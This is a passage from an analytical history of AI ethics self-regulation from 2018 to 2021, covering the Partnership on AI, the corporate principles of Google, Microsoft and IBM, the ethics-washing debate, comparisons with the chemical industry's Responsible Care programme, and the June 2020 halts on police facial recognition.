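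### The dispute over California's bail bill

The Partnership's first serious test on bias concerned risk-scoring tools like COMPAS. In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which would have abolished cash bail and expanded the use of risk scores in deciding whom to hold before trial. The bill required the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, to address any implicit bias in the tools. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council.

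Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, which was a member of the Partnership, objected along with three colleagues. Their research had led them to oppose such tools altogether. Ochigame's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019) recounts that one colleague complained that the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix, and so made the tools look legitimate. Another wrote that no non-profit had any power in the Partnership and that their presence lent it respectability. The group urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to resign the lab's membership. Ito kept the lab in the Partnership, but privately complained to a hedge-fund manager that it would "water down" the lab's attempts to stop the use of unreliable algorithms, such as pretrial risk scores.

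The staff did amend the statement. The final version noted that many experts think it is never just to detain someone on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a meek concession, and an easy one because none of the big companies in the Partnership sold pretrial risk tools.

The Partnership on AI published its full position in April 2019 in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which is tougher than that account suggests. The report lists ten requirements, mostly unmet, that any jurisdiction should weigh before using the tools further. Almost all the experts the staff consulted agreed that existing tools were not ready to help detain people without an individual hearing. The report also questions whether courts may decide one person's liberty using data about other people, a problem that better data could not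 solve. It advises lawmakers to compare the tools with other possible reforms as well as with the judges they would assist.

But the Partnership did not go as far as its critics wanted. Its members disagreed on whether improved tools could ever justify detention without a hearing, so the report leaves the question open and refers to requirements for "responsible deployment". *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, takes the position that Ochigame's group wanted, which is that states should end money bail and release most accused people without using such tools.

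Ochigame quotes internal emails, so the account of who objected to what is probably reliable, but it is weaker evidence about motives. Ochigame's broader thesis, that companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions, doesn't explain why the Partnership would protect a product its main funders did not sell. A simpler explanation is that a body with 80 members can publish only what most of them will accept, and more members will support setting conditions for a product's use than saying it should never be used. The members' objections may also have improved the final report, though Ochigame gives the Partnership little credit for this.

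Opponents of SB 10 forced a referendum, which Vice's *California bill would mandate crime prediction algorithms instead of cash bail* describes. In November 2020, voters rejected the law before it took effect.

### Access Now's departure and the Partnership's present role

Facial recognition was a harder case for the Partnership because two of its members, Amazon and Microsoft, were leading vendors, while several non-profit members, including the ACLU, were campaigning to ban government use of it. The Partnership published educational material on the technology but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

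Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its letter, the group wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also conceded that its aims differed from the Partnership's. Access Now wanted human rights assessments and outright bans, which it did not expect the Partnership ever to support.

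The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, answered in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership's programmes were only two years old. She said members had already made incremental changes and mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect faked videos, but she declined to name the companies involved in the Partnership's work on fairness. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose topics where it could have the most effect. That is a sensible rule for a small organisation, but facial recognition was also the subject on which its members had most to lose, and an outsider cannot tell which reason guided the Partnership. Amazon and Microsoft did pause sales of the technology to police in June 2020, during mass protests against police violence.

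Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were members in 2020 but are not on the Partnership's 2025 partner list. The ACLU is still on it, as are OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, but Anthropic, xAI and all Chinese developers are absent. Much of the Partnership's work is now on public policy, and it helped draft the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. For its tenth anniversary in 2026, it announced a public hub where organisations will report what they are doing, and a yearly report on whether those actions have results. It said that putting principles into practice requires "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept".

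### Principles at Microsoft and IBM

More companies began publishing their own principles in 2018. Microsoft listed six that January: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Buolamwini and Gebru had privately told the company about its software's error rates for darker-skinned women a few weeks earlier, though nothing shows that their warning prompted the list.

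IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency, published in May 2018, resemble a sales promise. They state that AI should augment human intelligence, that data and the insights drawn from them belong to their creator, and that AI systems must be transparent and explainable. The second principle mattered to IBM's customers, mostly businesses that feared a supplier might exploit their data. The three principles do not mention fairness, although IBM released a bias-testing toolkit a few months later.

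Microsoft and IBM both described qualities that a good product should have. Neither list ruled out a product.

### Project Maven and Google's principles

Google's principles did rule out some uses of AI, because its employees had pressured the company. In 2017 the US Defense Department had started Project Maven, a programme to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage using software. Google supplied some of the technology. When the contract became public in March 2018, the company said that its software flagged images for humans to review and was for non-offensive uses only. Employees replied that the military could use the results to choose targets. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter in April saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

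On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract after it expired in 2019. Six days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven objectives for AI. Google's AI should

1. be socially beneficial,
2. avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias,
3. be built and tested for safety,
4. be accountable to people,
5. incorporate privacy design principles,
6. uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and
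7. be made available for uses that accord with these principles.

Pichai added four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. Each came with a qualification that somebody would have to interpret.

| Excluded use | What Google still had to decide |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Whether the benefits "substantially outweigh" a material risk, in which case Google could proceed |
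| Weapons and other technologies that cause or directly facilitate injury to people | Whether injury was the "principal purpose or implementation" |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Which norms count as accepted |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Which principles are "widely accepted", and what the purpose is |

The protest ended the Maven contract and led to these rules, but the rules might not have excluded a similar contract. Software that labels objects in a video has many uses, and Google had already argued that its part in Maven was non-offensive. Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

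Still, the principles cost Google money. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may have given up less than it seems. In December it said it would not yet sell general-purpose facial recognition through its cloud service, while Amazon was selling the technology to the police. These decisions are about the best evidence from the period that voluntary principles can restrain a company.

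At the end of 2018, Google described how it reviewed proposed products and deals. A team that included social scientists, ethicists and human rights specialists made the first assessment. Senior experts from across the company advised on technical questions, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases, including those that affected several products. The company said it had completed more than 100 reviews. It did not publish them, so outsiders could not see how often reviewers had rejected profitable proposals or how the council interpreted phrases like "principal purpose".

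The employees had more leverage than the auditors of face-analysis products did. Auditors can embarrass a company by publishing a benchmark, but engineers can stop a project by refusing to work on it or leaving for a competitor. Their leverage lasts only while enough of them care about the same issue and the company finds them hard to replace. Google dropped the weapons exclusion in 2025.

### Google's advisory council

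In March 2019 Google tried to add outside advice through an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would have had eight members and met four times that year. Its subjects were to include military uses of AI, help for authoritarian states, and algorithms that produce unequal results for different groups (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*).

The members of Google's council included the economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to another member, the head of a drone company. Acquisti withdrew within days, and Google cancelled the council on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it.

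Both sides in the argument over James had a case. Her opponents asked why a company that promised to avoid unfair bias would take advice on it from someone who opposed legal protections for a group at risk. Her defenders answered that about half of American voters are conservative and that advice from people who already agree with the company is of little use. But the argument over membership drew attention away from how little the council could do, whoever sat on it. It could advise Google four times a year, and Google had not promised to follow the advice, give members its internal reviews, or explain itself when it disagreed.

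### Chinese developers

Chinese companies published principles over the same two years. In May 2018 Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, set out four principles and put safety and controllability first. The others were equal access to AI, helping people learn and grow, and giving them more freedom. In September 2018 Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. That October Baidu became the first Chinese company to join the Partnership on AI, which it left in 2020.

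In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, issued the Beijing AI Principles together with leading universities and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Seven of the fifteen principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. Under the principles, developers should make systems as fair as possible, reduce discrimination and bias, and make their systems easier to trace and audit. The governance principles go beyond what American companies promised, with clauses on protecting employment and on international cooperation to avoid a harmful AI race. Because a state-backed institute led the drafting, the principles were never purely self-regulation, but they carried no penalties.

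Megvii, the maker of Face++, had barely responded to the Gender Shades audit. In July 2019 it published guidelines committing it to fairness, human oversight and the protection of personal data, and it set up an ethics committee. In October the US government put Megvii on a trade blacklist, saying that it was implicated in the repression and high-tech surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Megvii rejected the accusation. Outsiders could not judge the accusation from the guidelines, because the company published nothing that would let them check what its customers did with the product.

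### What the documents had in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI ethics principles or guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. The collection includes Microsoft's, IBM's and Google's principles and the Partnership's tenets. None of the 84 came from China, and Africa and South America were represented only through international organisations.

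The researchers sorted the contents under eleven principles and counted how many documents mentioned each.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% |
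| Trust | 28 | 33% |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, but the top five each appear in more than half. Defenders of self-regulation could reasonably call this progress. A few years earlier Google had treated a racist label as a bug, and now companies, governments and charities on several continents were using the same words for what they wanted to prevent.

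Jobin and colleagues found much less agreement about what the words meant. The documents differed on how to interpret each principle, why it mattered, whom and what it applied to, and how to put it into practice. On transparency, some authors wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose how they used data, a system's limitations, or who had invested in it. The documents rarely defined responsibility or accountability. Some held the developer or designer accountable, others an institution or the whole industry, and a few authors debated whether to hold the AI itself accountable.

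The count of 68 documents for justice and fairness makes agreement look greater than it was, because a document qualified if it mentioned any of a long list of ideas, including diversity, bias, equal access, and the right to challenge a decision. A company that promised more diverse training data and a charity that demanded a right of appeal both counted towards the total.

Some of the differences reflected the writers' interests. Companies referred to discrimination, a word with legal consequences, much less often than to fairness or bias. They mostly proposed technical ways to make systems more transparent, whereas data protection offices and non-profits were the main groups to propose audits. Companies also tended to stress the need to build public trust in AI, while a few other authors warned that trust could reduce scrutiny.

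Later surveys covered more documents but found much the same thing. A review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) found agreement on general principles but sharp disagreement over what to do in practice.

### What "unfair bias" leaves open

Google's second objective was to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". In explaining it, Pichai acknowledged that telling fair from unfair bias "is not always simple" and differs between cultures. Anyone who applies the objective to a real product has to make several decisions that it does not settle, although it reads like a rule that a product either meets or breaks.

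Whether the 2018 version of IBM's gender classifier, which outsiders had measured twice, avoided unfair bias depends on the standard used. IBM had halved the old version's error rate for darker-skinned women, but Microsoft's product showed that it could have done far better. By IBM's own method of counting, only a small error remained. Someone who thinks software should not guess people's gender at all would reject all three comparisons. The Partnership's report on risk tools describes much the same choice of standards, between perfect fairness, the fairest result the data allow, an improvement on current practice, and an improvement on the available alternatives. It warns that the first two give ambiguous answers because there are "highly defensible but incompatible definitions of fairness".

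The developer also has to decide which groups to compare. Pichai named characteristics such as race, gender, income and religious belief but did not mention combinations of them, although Gender Shades had shown that combinations matter. Comparing some of these groups requires the company to know details such as its users' religion or sexual orientation, and collecting that information may conflict with the fifth objective, on privacy.

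The word "reinforcing" raises a separate difficulty. Suppose that 10% of chief executives are women. If an image search for chief executives shows 10% women, it matches the real proportion but may strengthen the idea that the job is for men. Showing 50% misstates the proportion but may weaken that idea. Ranking images by users' clicks might produce less than 10%. Each of these results is biased by some definition, so the company has to decide which bias is unfair.

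In response to a failure, Google could delay a product, warn customers, restrict its use or remove a feature, as it did with the gorilla label. The clause doesn't specify how large a gap must be before Google has to do any of these.

A company that sells hundreds of products in many countries cannot set a number for every case in a one-page statement of principles. Laws contain vague words too, but people other than the regulated company interpret them. Since 1978, for instance, US employment regulators have used a rule of thumb that a hiring procedure deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If an employer selects 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 70%, and the employer may have to justify the procedure to a regulator or a court. The threshold is crude, and lawyers have argued about it for decades, but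 the employer cannot choose it after seeing the results.

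## The dispute over ethics washing and binding law, 2018–2021

Under its own principles, Google alone decided whether it had avoided unfair bias. From 2018, a growing number of academics and activists argued that companies preferred to judge themselves. They accused companies of ethics washing, which meant displaying ethical concern to improve their image or avoid regulation. Defenders of self-regulation replied that companies could do what legislatures could not. Much of the argument was about motives, which outsiders can rarely establish. The American chemical industry's record offers better evidence, and so do the events of June 2020, when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each halted some sales of facial recognition.

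### The case for self-regulation

Google argued in an early 2019 white paper on AI governance that self-regulation and co-regulation, within the limits of existing laws, had largely prevented bad uses of AI so far and would remain enough in most cases.

One argument for self-regulation is that the people who build a system usually know best what it can do and what a repair would cost. A lawmaker who wanted to regulate face analysis in 2016 would have had to specify a test before anyone had built a benchmark that could reveal the problem. Companies can also usually act faster than legislatures. IBM had a new gender classifier ready 66 days after Buolamwini and Gebru privately warned it about the old one.

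Companies also work across borders, where no single government has authority, as the business scholar Andrew King points out in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Some international problems have no public body that could regulate them, so without private rules there may be no rules at all.

Finally, a voluntary practice can serve as a trial for a law. If the practice works badly, a company can drop it within weeks, whereas a bad statute may last for decades. American toy makers, for example, followed a voluntary safety standard for decades before it became mandatory.

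These are good arguments, but they don't all support doing without law. The last one depends on a law eventually coming. Speed is also a weakness, because a company can withdraw a promise as fast as it made it. And a company that is well placed to find a flaw may not look for it, as Gender Shades suggested.

King's example of successful self-regulation is a fishery at Port Lincoln in Australia, where fishermen cut their own catch limits and ended up with more lobsters and higher profits. Overfishing hurts the fishermen themselves, but as King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through its reputation. A trade association can protect that reputation by changing what the public believes without reducing emissions. A biased face classifier is more like pollution than overfishing, because most of the harm falls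 on people outside the company.

### Ethics in place of law

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the phrase "ethics washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a Cambridge conference in May 2018. Wagner argues that policymakers who could not or would not regulate technology had turned to ethics as the easy option. His corporate example is a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. She was claiming a standard higher than the law, yet she blamed the British government for the unlawful transfer of patients' records to the company.

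Wagner is equally critical of governments. In 2018 the European Commission planned to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which was already law. Restating legal rights as ethical guidance makes them look optional. Wagner feared that the Commission would enforce the rights only after companies had violated them so often and so publicly that it had to act.

He does not reject corporate ethics, and offers six minimum criteria for telling serious commitments from cosmetic ones. Google's 2018 principles do poorly on most of them.

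| Wagner's criterion | Google's 2018 principles |
|---|---|
| Early and regular involvement of everyone concerned | Employees forced the issue, but outsiders had no regular role |
| Independent outside oversight | None; Google cancelled its purely advisory council within weeks |
| Openness about why it took each decision | Google counted its reviews but did not publish them |
| A stable list of values, with reasons for the choice | Partly; the ban on weapons lasted until 2025 |
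| No substitution of ethics for human rights | Partly; Google excluded some violations, as it interpreted them |
| A clear statement of what happens if the commitments and the law conflict | None |

Wagner's larger claim, that ethics displaces regulation, is harder to test because nobody knows which laws would have passed without the principles. In Europe, the Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines in April 2019 and the Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, so the guidelines at least did not prevent a law. The United States passed no comparable federal law, but ethical principles may not be the reason, since Congress has also failed to regulate many industries that never published any.

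Ochigame's article in The Intercept explains something that Wagner's does not, which is why companies sometimes ask for laws. It divides the possibilities for any technology into three:

1. no legal regulation, so that principles remain voluntary;
2. moderate regulation, which requires technical adjustments that do little damage to profits; and
3. restrictive regulation, which limits or bans the technology.

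Ochigame argues that the industry supports voluntary principles and moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments, but opposes regulation that would restrict or ban the technology. Large companies may even prefer moderate regulation to none, because they can afford compliance teams and smaller competitors often can't. Talk of "bias" and "fairness" helps make technical adjustment look like the natural remedy. Cynthia Dwork, whose 2012 paper helped found the study of algorithmic fairness, told Ochigame that Microsoft's managers had encouraged the work because the company was building an advertising system and wanted it to be "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame does not doubt Dwork's sincerity.

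Almost any behaviour fits this account, which is its weakness. It can treat a company's opposition to a law as avoiding regulation and its support for one as steering regulation. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (De Laat, 2021) studied 24 AI companies that had committed to principles and found that about ten had publicly endorsed government regulation, mostly of high-risk uses. The companies saw this as a sensible middle course between no rules and outright bans. Ochigame would class it as the second option on the list. A fairer test is whether the law a company asks for would stop it from selling something it currently sells.

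### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Many lists of AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respecting patients' choices, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly. This gave the lists some credibility, since medicine has used its principles with reasonable success. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that doctors have four kinds of support that AI developers lack.

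Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. A company's managers owe their main duty to shareholders, and the person an AI system judges is often not the customer. Medicine also has a long history of correcting itself after disasters. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was paternalistic. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code in 1947, and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, helped bring about a federal research law in 1974.

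Medicine also uses ethics committees, precedents and detailed codes to turn principles into decisions about particular patients. Patients can sue for malpractice, and a medical board can take away a doctor's licence, but a software engineer expelled from a professional society can keep working as an engineer.

Mittelstadt cites some evidence that punishment matters. A study found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on software engineers' decisions. A meta-analysis of research on codes in general found that having one made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation made it part of its culture and enforced it.

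One objection is that hospitals need money too, and private companies develop most drugs. Mittelstadt answers, correctly, that strict laws govern both. But this means that principles never succeeded by themselves in medicine, so his comparison supports adding enforcement to AI principles more than giving up on them. Developers could also acquire some of what they lack. Mittelstadt suggests independent audits, and licences for people who build high-risk systems such as police facial recognition.

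Licensing individuals would still leave the main decisions with their employers, a problem Mittelstadt recognises. Green (2021) emphasises it more in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*. Individual engineers rarely set company strategy, executives can keep them from knowing what a project is for, and those who object often resign or lose their jobs. Green thinks the biggest improvements have come from workers, activists, journalists and scholars acting together, and Google's withdrawal from Project Maven fits this view well.

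### Company money in universities

Companies pay for much of the research at the universities that might judge them if they cannot judge themselves. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger complained in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) that technology firms were funding ethics research to create an illusion of action and stall real regulation.

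*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) tried to measure industry funding of academics by checking the published CVs of computer science research professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from any of 14 large technology companies.

| Professors at the four universities | Had company funding, of those whose funding was known | Of all professors, including those whose funding was unknown |
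|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 77 of 267 (29%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 48 of 135 (36%) |
| Published on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 19 of 49 (39%) |

On a broader measure that also counts past jobs, internships and doctoral fellowships, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had a financial tie to the companies. In *Nature* and *Science*, 10 of 17 opinion articles on AI's effects on society had at least one author with such a tie.

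The conflict of interest is real, but the table gives little support to the idea that companies singled out ethics researchers for funding. Professors who published on ethics were no more likely to have company funding than AI professors in general. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, and they say they cannot prove intent.

They chose tobacco companies for the comparison partly to provoke a gut reaction, because colleagues had assumed that peer review would guard against any influence. By 1986 the tobacco industry's research council boasted that it had spent $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Many were good science, but most did not concern smoking's effects on health. Internal documents exposed in later litigation showed that this was deliberate, but nobody has comparable documents for AI ethics as a whole.

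Company money does not stop individuals from criticising companies. Gebru audited Microsoft while she worked there, and Mittelstadt discloses that DeepMind once funded some of his conference travel. The more serious worry is research that nobody proposes because nobody would fund it, which counting grants would not reveal. Google has itself cited funding as a reason to doubt research when that helped its case. It questioned the findings of a watchdog group, the Campaign for Accountability, because Google's rival Oracle had funded the group.

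### Ethics bashing

By 2019 some critics were treating the word "ethics" itself as a sign of bad faith. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls this a mistake. She agrees that companies have used ethics as a cover and as an argument for deregulation, but she objects to treating moral philosophy as a communications strategy, a rival to political organising, or ivory-tower talk. In her view, moral philosophy is a way of questioning any arrangement, including a company's ethics board.

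The COMPAS dispute supports her point. If a legislature had taken the choice of fairness measure away from Northpointe, it would still have faced the moral question of whether equal predictive value or equal false-positive rates mattered more. Law can also serve the powerful. In an article in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special journal issue that Green edited, Salomé Viljoen describes law as contested ground, much like ethics, and argues that law helped create the industry's ethical crises.

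Most of the criticisms still hold after Bietti's reply. Mittelstadt calls ethics a process and criticises the lack of institutions, so he and Bietti hardly disagree. Wagner's criteria are meant to distinguish serious ethics from ethics washing. The concern about funding would apply equally to philosophy and computer science departments.

Ochigame's article is less convincing when it calls AI ethics a field "conjured by a corporate lobby". Friedman and Nissenbaum were writing about biased software in 1996, long before this corporate funding began, and who funds an argument does not determine whether it is right. Ochigame's claim about which laws companies favour still stands, because it does not depend on dismissing the field.

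Some companies also acted on their principles. De Laat searched for evidence that his 24 companies had put their principles into practice, and concluded that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mainly by developing and releasing software tools. He cleared those three of ethics washing. His standard was low, since a company can release a tool for detecting bias without delaying any product that fails the test. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activism and academia and also found that firms varied considerably in how they used ethics. "Ethics washing" therefore describes the whole industry poorly, and the charge should be made against particular companies, with evidence.

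### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Researchers had studied self-regulation in other industries long before AI companies tried it. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Over the 1980s the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the industry's output, launched a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and required all members to take part.

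The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures but not results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but the code set no amount, so a firm could comply by using less office paper. Every year each firm assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the assessment, which no outsider had to verify. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

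King and Lenox could measure the results because American law required factories to report their toxic emissions. They examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and industry.

The firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. In the main estimates, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, a method that relies mostly on the few firms that joined or left. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme did not make its members improve faster than to conclude that it held them back. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by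 nearly half. Members could have published impressive figures about their own progress, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the programme had contributed little to it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, covered a longer period (1988 to 2001) and tried to correct for differences between firms that chose to join and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The programme seems to have worked better against accidents, reducing them by 0.7 to 3 per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. One plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

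The industry responded to the criticism. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005 all members needed third-party certification. King wrote in his essay for the Tuck School of Business that the reforms seemed to be having a positive effect.

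Later evidence is less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. An outside check may achieve little if the certifier confirms that a firm has a management system but nobody limits the firm's emissions.

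The programme still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits. Since 2017, members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45%. Their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, and 14% more facilities report them. There is no comparison group, so these figures do not measure the programme's effect.

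King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which one scholar judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessments, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

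### Why a firm might skip testing

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry. A game with invented numbers shows why this makes voluntary schemes fragile. Suppose two firms sell AI systems. Testing a system for bias costs a firm 4. Each firm that does not test lowers both firms' results by 3 through lost public trust, because the public cannot tell the firms apart. The table gives one firm's result.

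| | The other firm tests | The other firm skips |
|---|---|---|
| This firm tests | −4 | −4 − 3 = −7 |
| This firm skips | −3 | −3 − 3 = −6 |

Whatever the other firm does, skipping leaves this firm better off by 1. The other firm faces the same choice, so both skip and end up with −6, when testing would have left both with −4. A joint promise to test does not change any number in the table. With ten firms, each still gains only 1 by skipping, but if everyone skips, each firm loses 30.

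A penalty changes the decision only if its expected cost, the probability of detection multiplied by the fine, is more than 1. With a fine of 10 and a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost is 2, so firms test. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected cost is 0.5, and firms still skip testing unless the fine exceeds 20. A regulator without inspectors therefore needs very large fines, and an industry body that never expels anyone imposes an expected penalty of zero.

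The public, as well as governments, can impose the penalty. If people could see which firm had skipped testing and blamed only that firm, it would bear the whole loss of 6, and testing for 4 would be cheaper. Gender Shades worked roughly this way by publishing an error rate next to each company's name. A shared seal of approval can have the opposite effect, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", because membership makes good and bad firms look alike.

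A famous firm may also test even when there is no penalty for not testing, because it has more to lose when trust in the industry falls. If it lost 5 instead of 3 from its own untested system, it would do better to test. This may help explain why de Laat found the most activity among the largest companies.

Customers can penalise a company's failure if they suffer from it, can recognise it, and can buy elsewhere. A business worried about its data could hold IBM to its promise that customers owned their data. The defendants whom COMPAS scored could not switch vendors, because the courts were the customers.

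### Responsive regulation

Constant inspection and heavy fines are expensive, and they can antagonise firms that would have behaved well anyway. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator start with persuasion and become tougher only if a firm does not cooperate. The steps form a pyramid, with advice and warnings at the base, then civil and criminal penalties, and loss of the firm's licence at the top. Most cases should end near the base, because firms know that the regulator can impose the harsher penalties.

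Ayres and Braithwaite also describe enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and breaking them is an offence. The rules still draw on the firm's knowledge of its own systems, but the firm is no longer free to ignore them. They want public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator, so that the agency and the industry do not become too friendly. Gunningham (1994), who studied Responsible Care early on, found in *Policing Pollution* that it suffered from the kind of collective action problems that the two-firm game illustrates.

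According to Ochigame in The Intercept, David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, suggested to Joichi Ito that search and social media companies should have a body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, but FINRA can fine and bar brokers, and a federal agency oversees it. Ito was doubtful because he thought industry groups represented civil society poorly.

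Responsive regulation partly supports both sides of the ethics-washing dispute. It holds, as the companies did, that persuasion should come first and that firms can write good rules, but also, as the critics did, that someone must be able to punish firms. It also needs a regulator that can detect breaches and will deal with the same firms again. Between 2018 and 2021, American discrimination and consumer laws covered some uses of AI, but no agency inspected face recognition products before vendors sold them to the police, and there were few penalties to turn to if persuasion failed.

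### Police facial recognition

In July 2018 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked Congress to regulate facial recognition. That December he argued, in much the same terms as the two-firm game, that companies that acted responsibly would lose business to those that did not, and that only a law could set a minimum standard for all of them. In April 2019 he said that Microsoft had refused to sell the technology to a California law enforcement agency that wanted to use it in officers' cars and body cameras.

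Some cities went further than Microsoft wanted. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California and Somerville in Massachusetts banned their own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. Microsoft lobbied instead for a law in its home state of Washington, which passed it in March 2020. The bill's sponsor, Joe Nguyen, was a state senator who also worked for Microsoft. The law lets public agencies use the technology if they publish a report on it, train people to review its results and, in most cases, get a court order before tracking someone. Vendors must allow independent tests and, if the tests show unfair differences between groups, plan a remedy within 90 days.

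The Washington law is the moderate regulation that Ochigame describes. Microsoft was not then selling facial recognition to the police, so the law banned none of its existing sales. But it would require vendors to public agencies to act on flaws like those that IBM and Microsoft had fixed voluntarily after Gender Shades. The state's branch of the ACLU opposed the law and wanted a moratorium.

In late May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. Within three days in June, three companies announced very different halts.

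| | Announcement in June 2020 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | Stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition to any customer, with no end date | In 2023 won a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching, and said this was not general-purpose |
| Amazon, 10 June | Barred police from using Rekognition for one year, except to help find missing or trafficked people | Extended the bar indefinitely in May 2021; its terms now apply the bar to face matching by police departments in criminal investigations |
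| Microsoft, 11 June | Promised not to sell to US police departments until Congress passed a law grounded in human rights | In 2022 restricted access to its face services; in 2024 barred US police from using its cloud-based OpenAI models for facial recognition |

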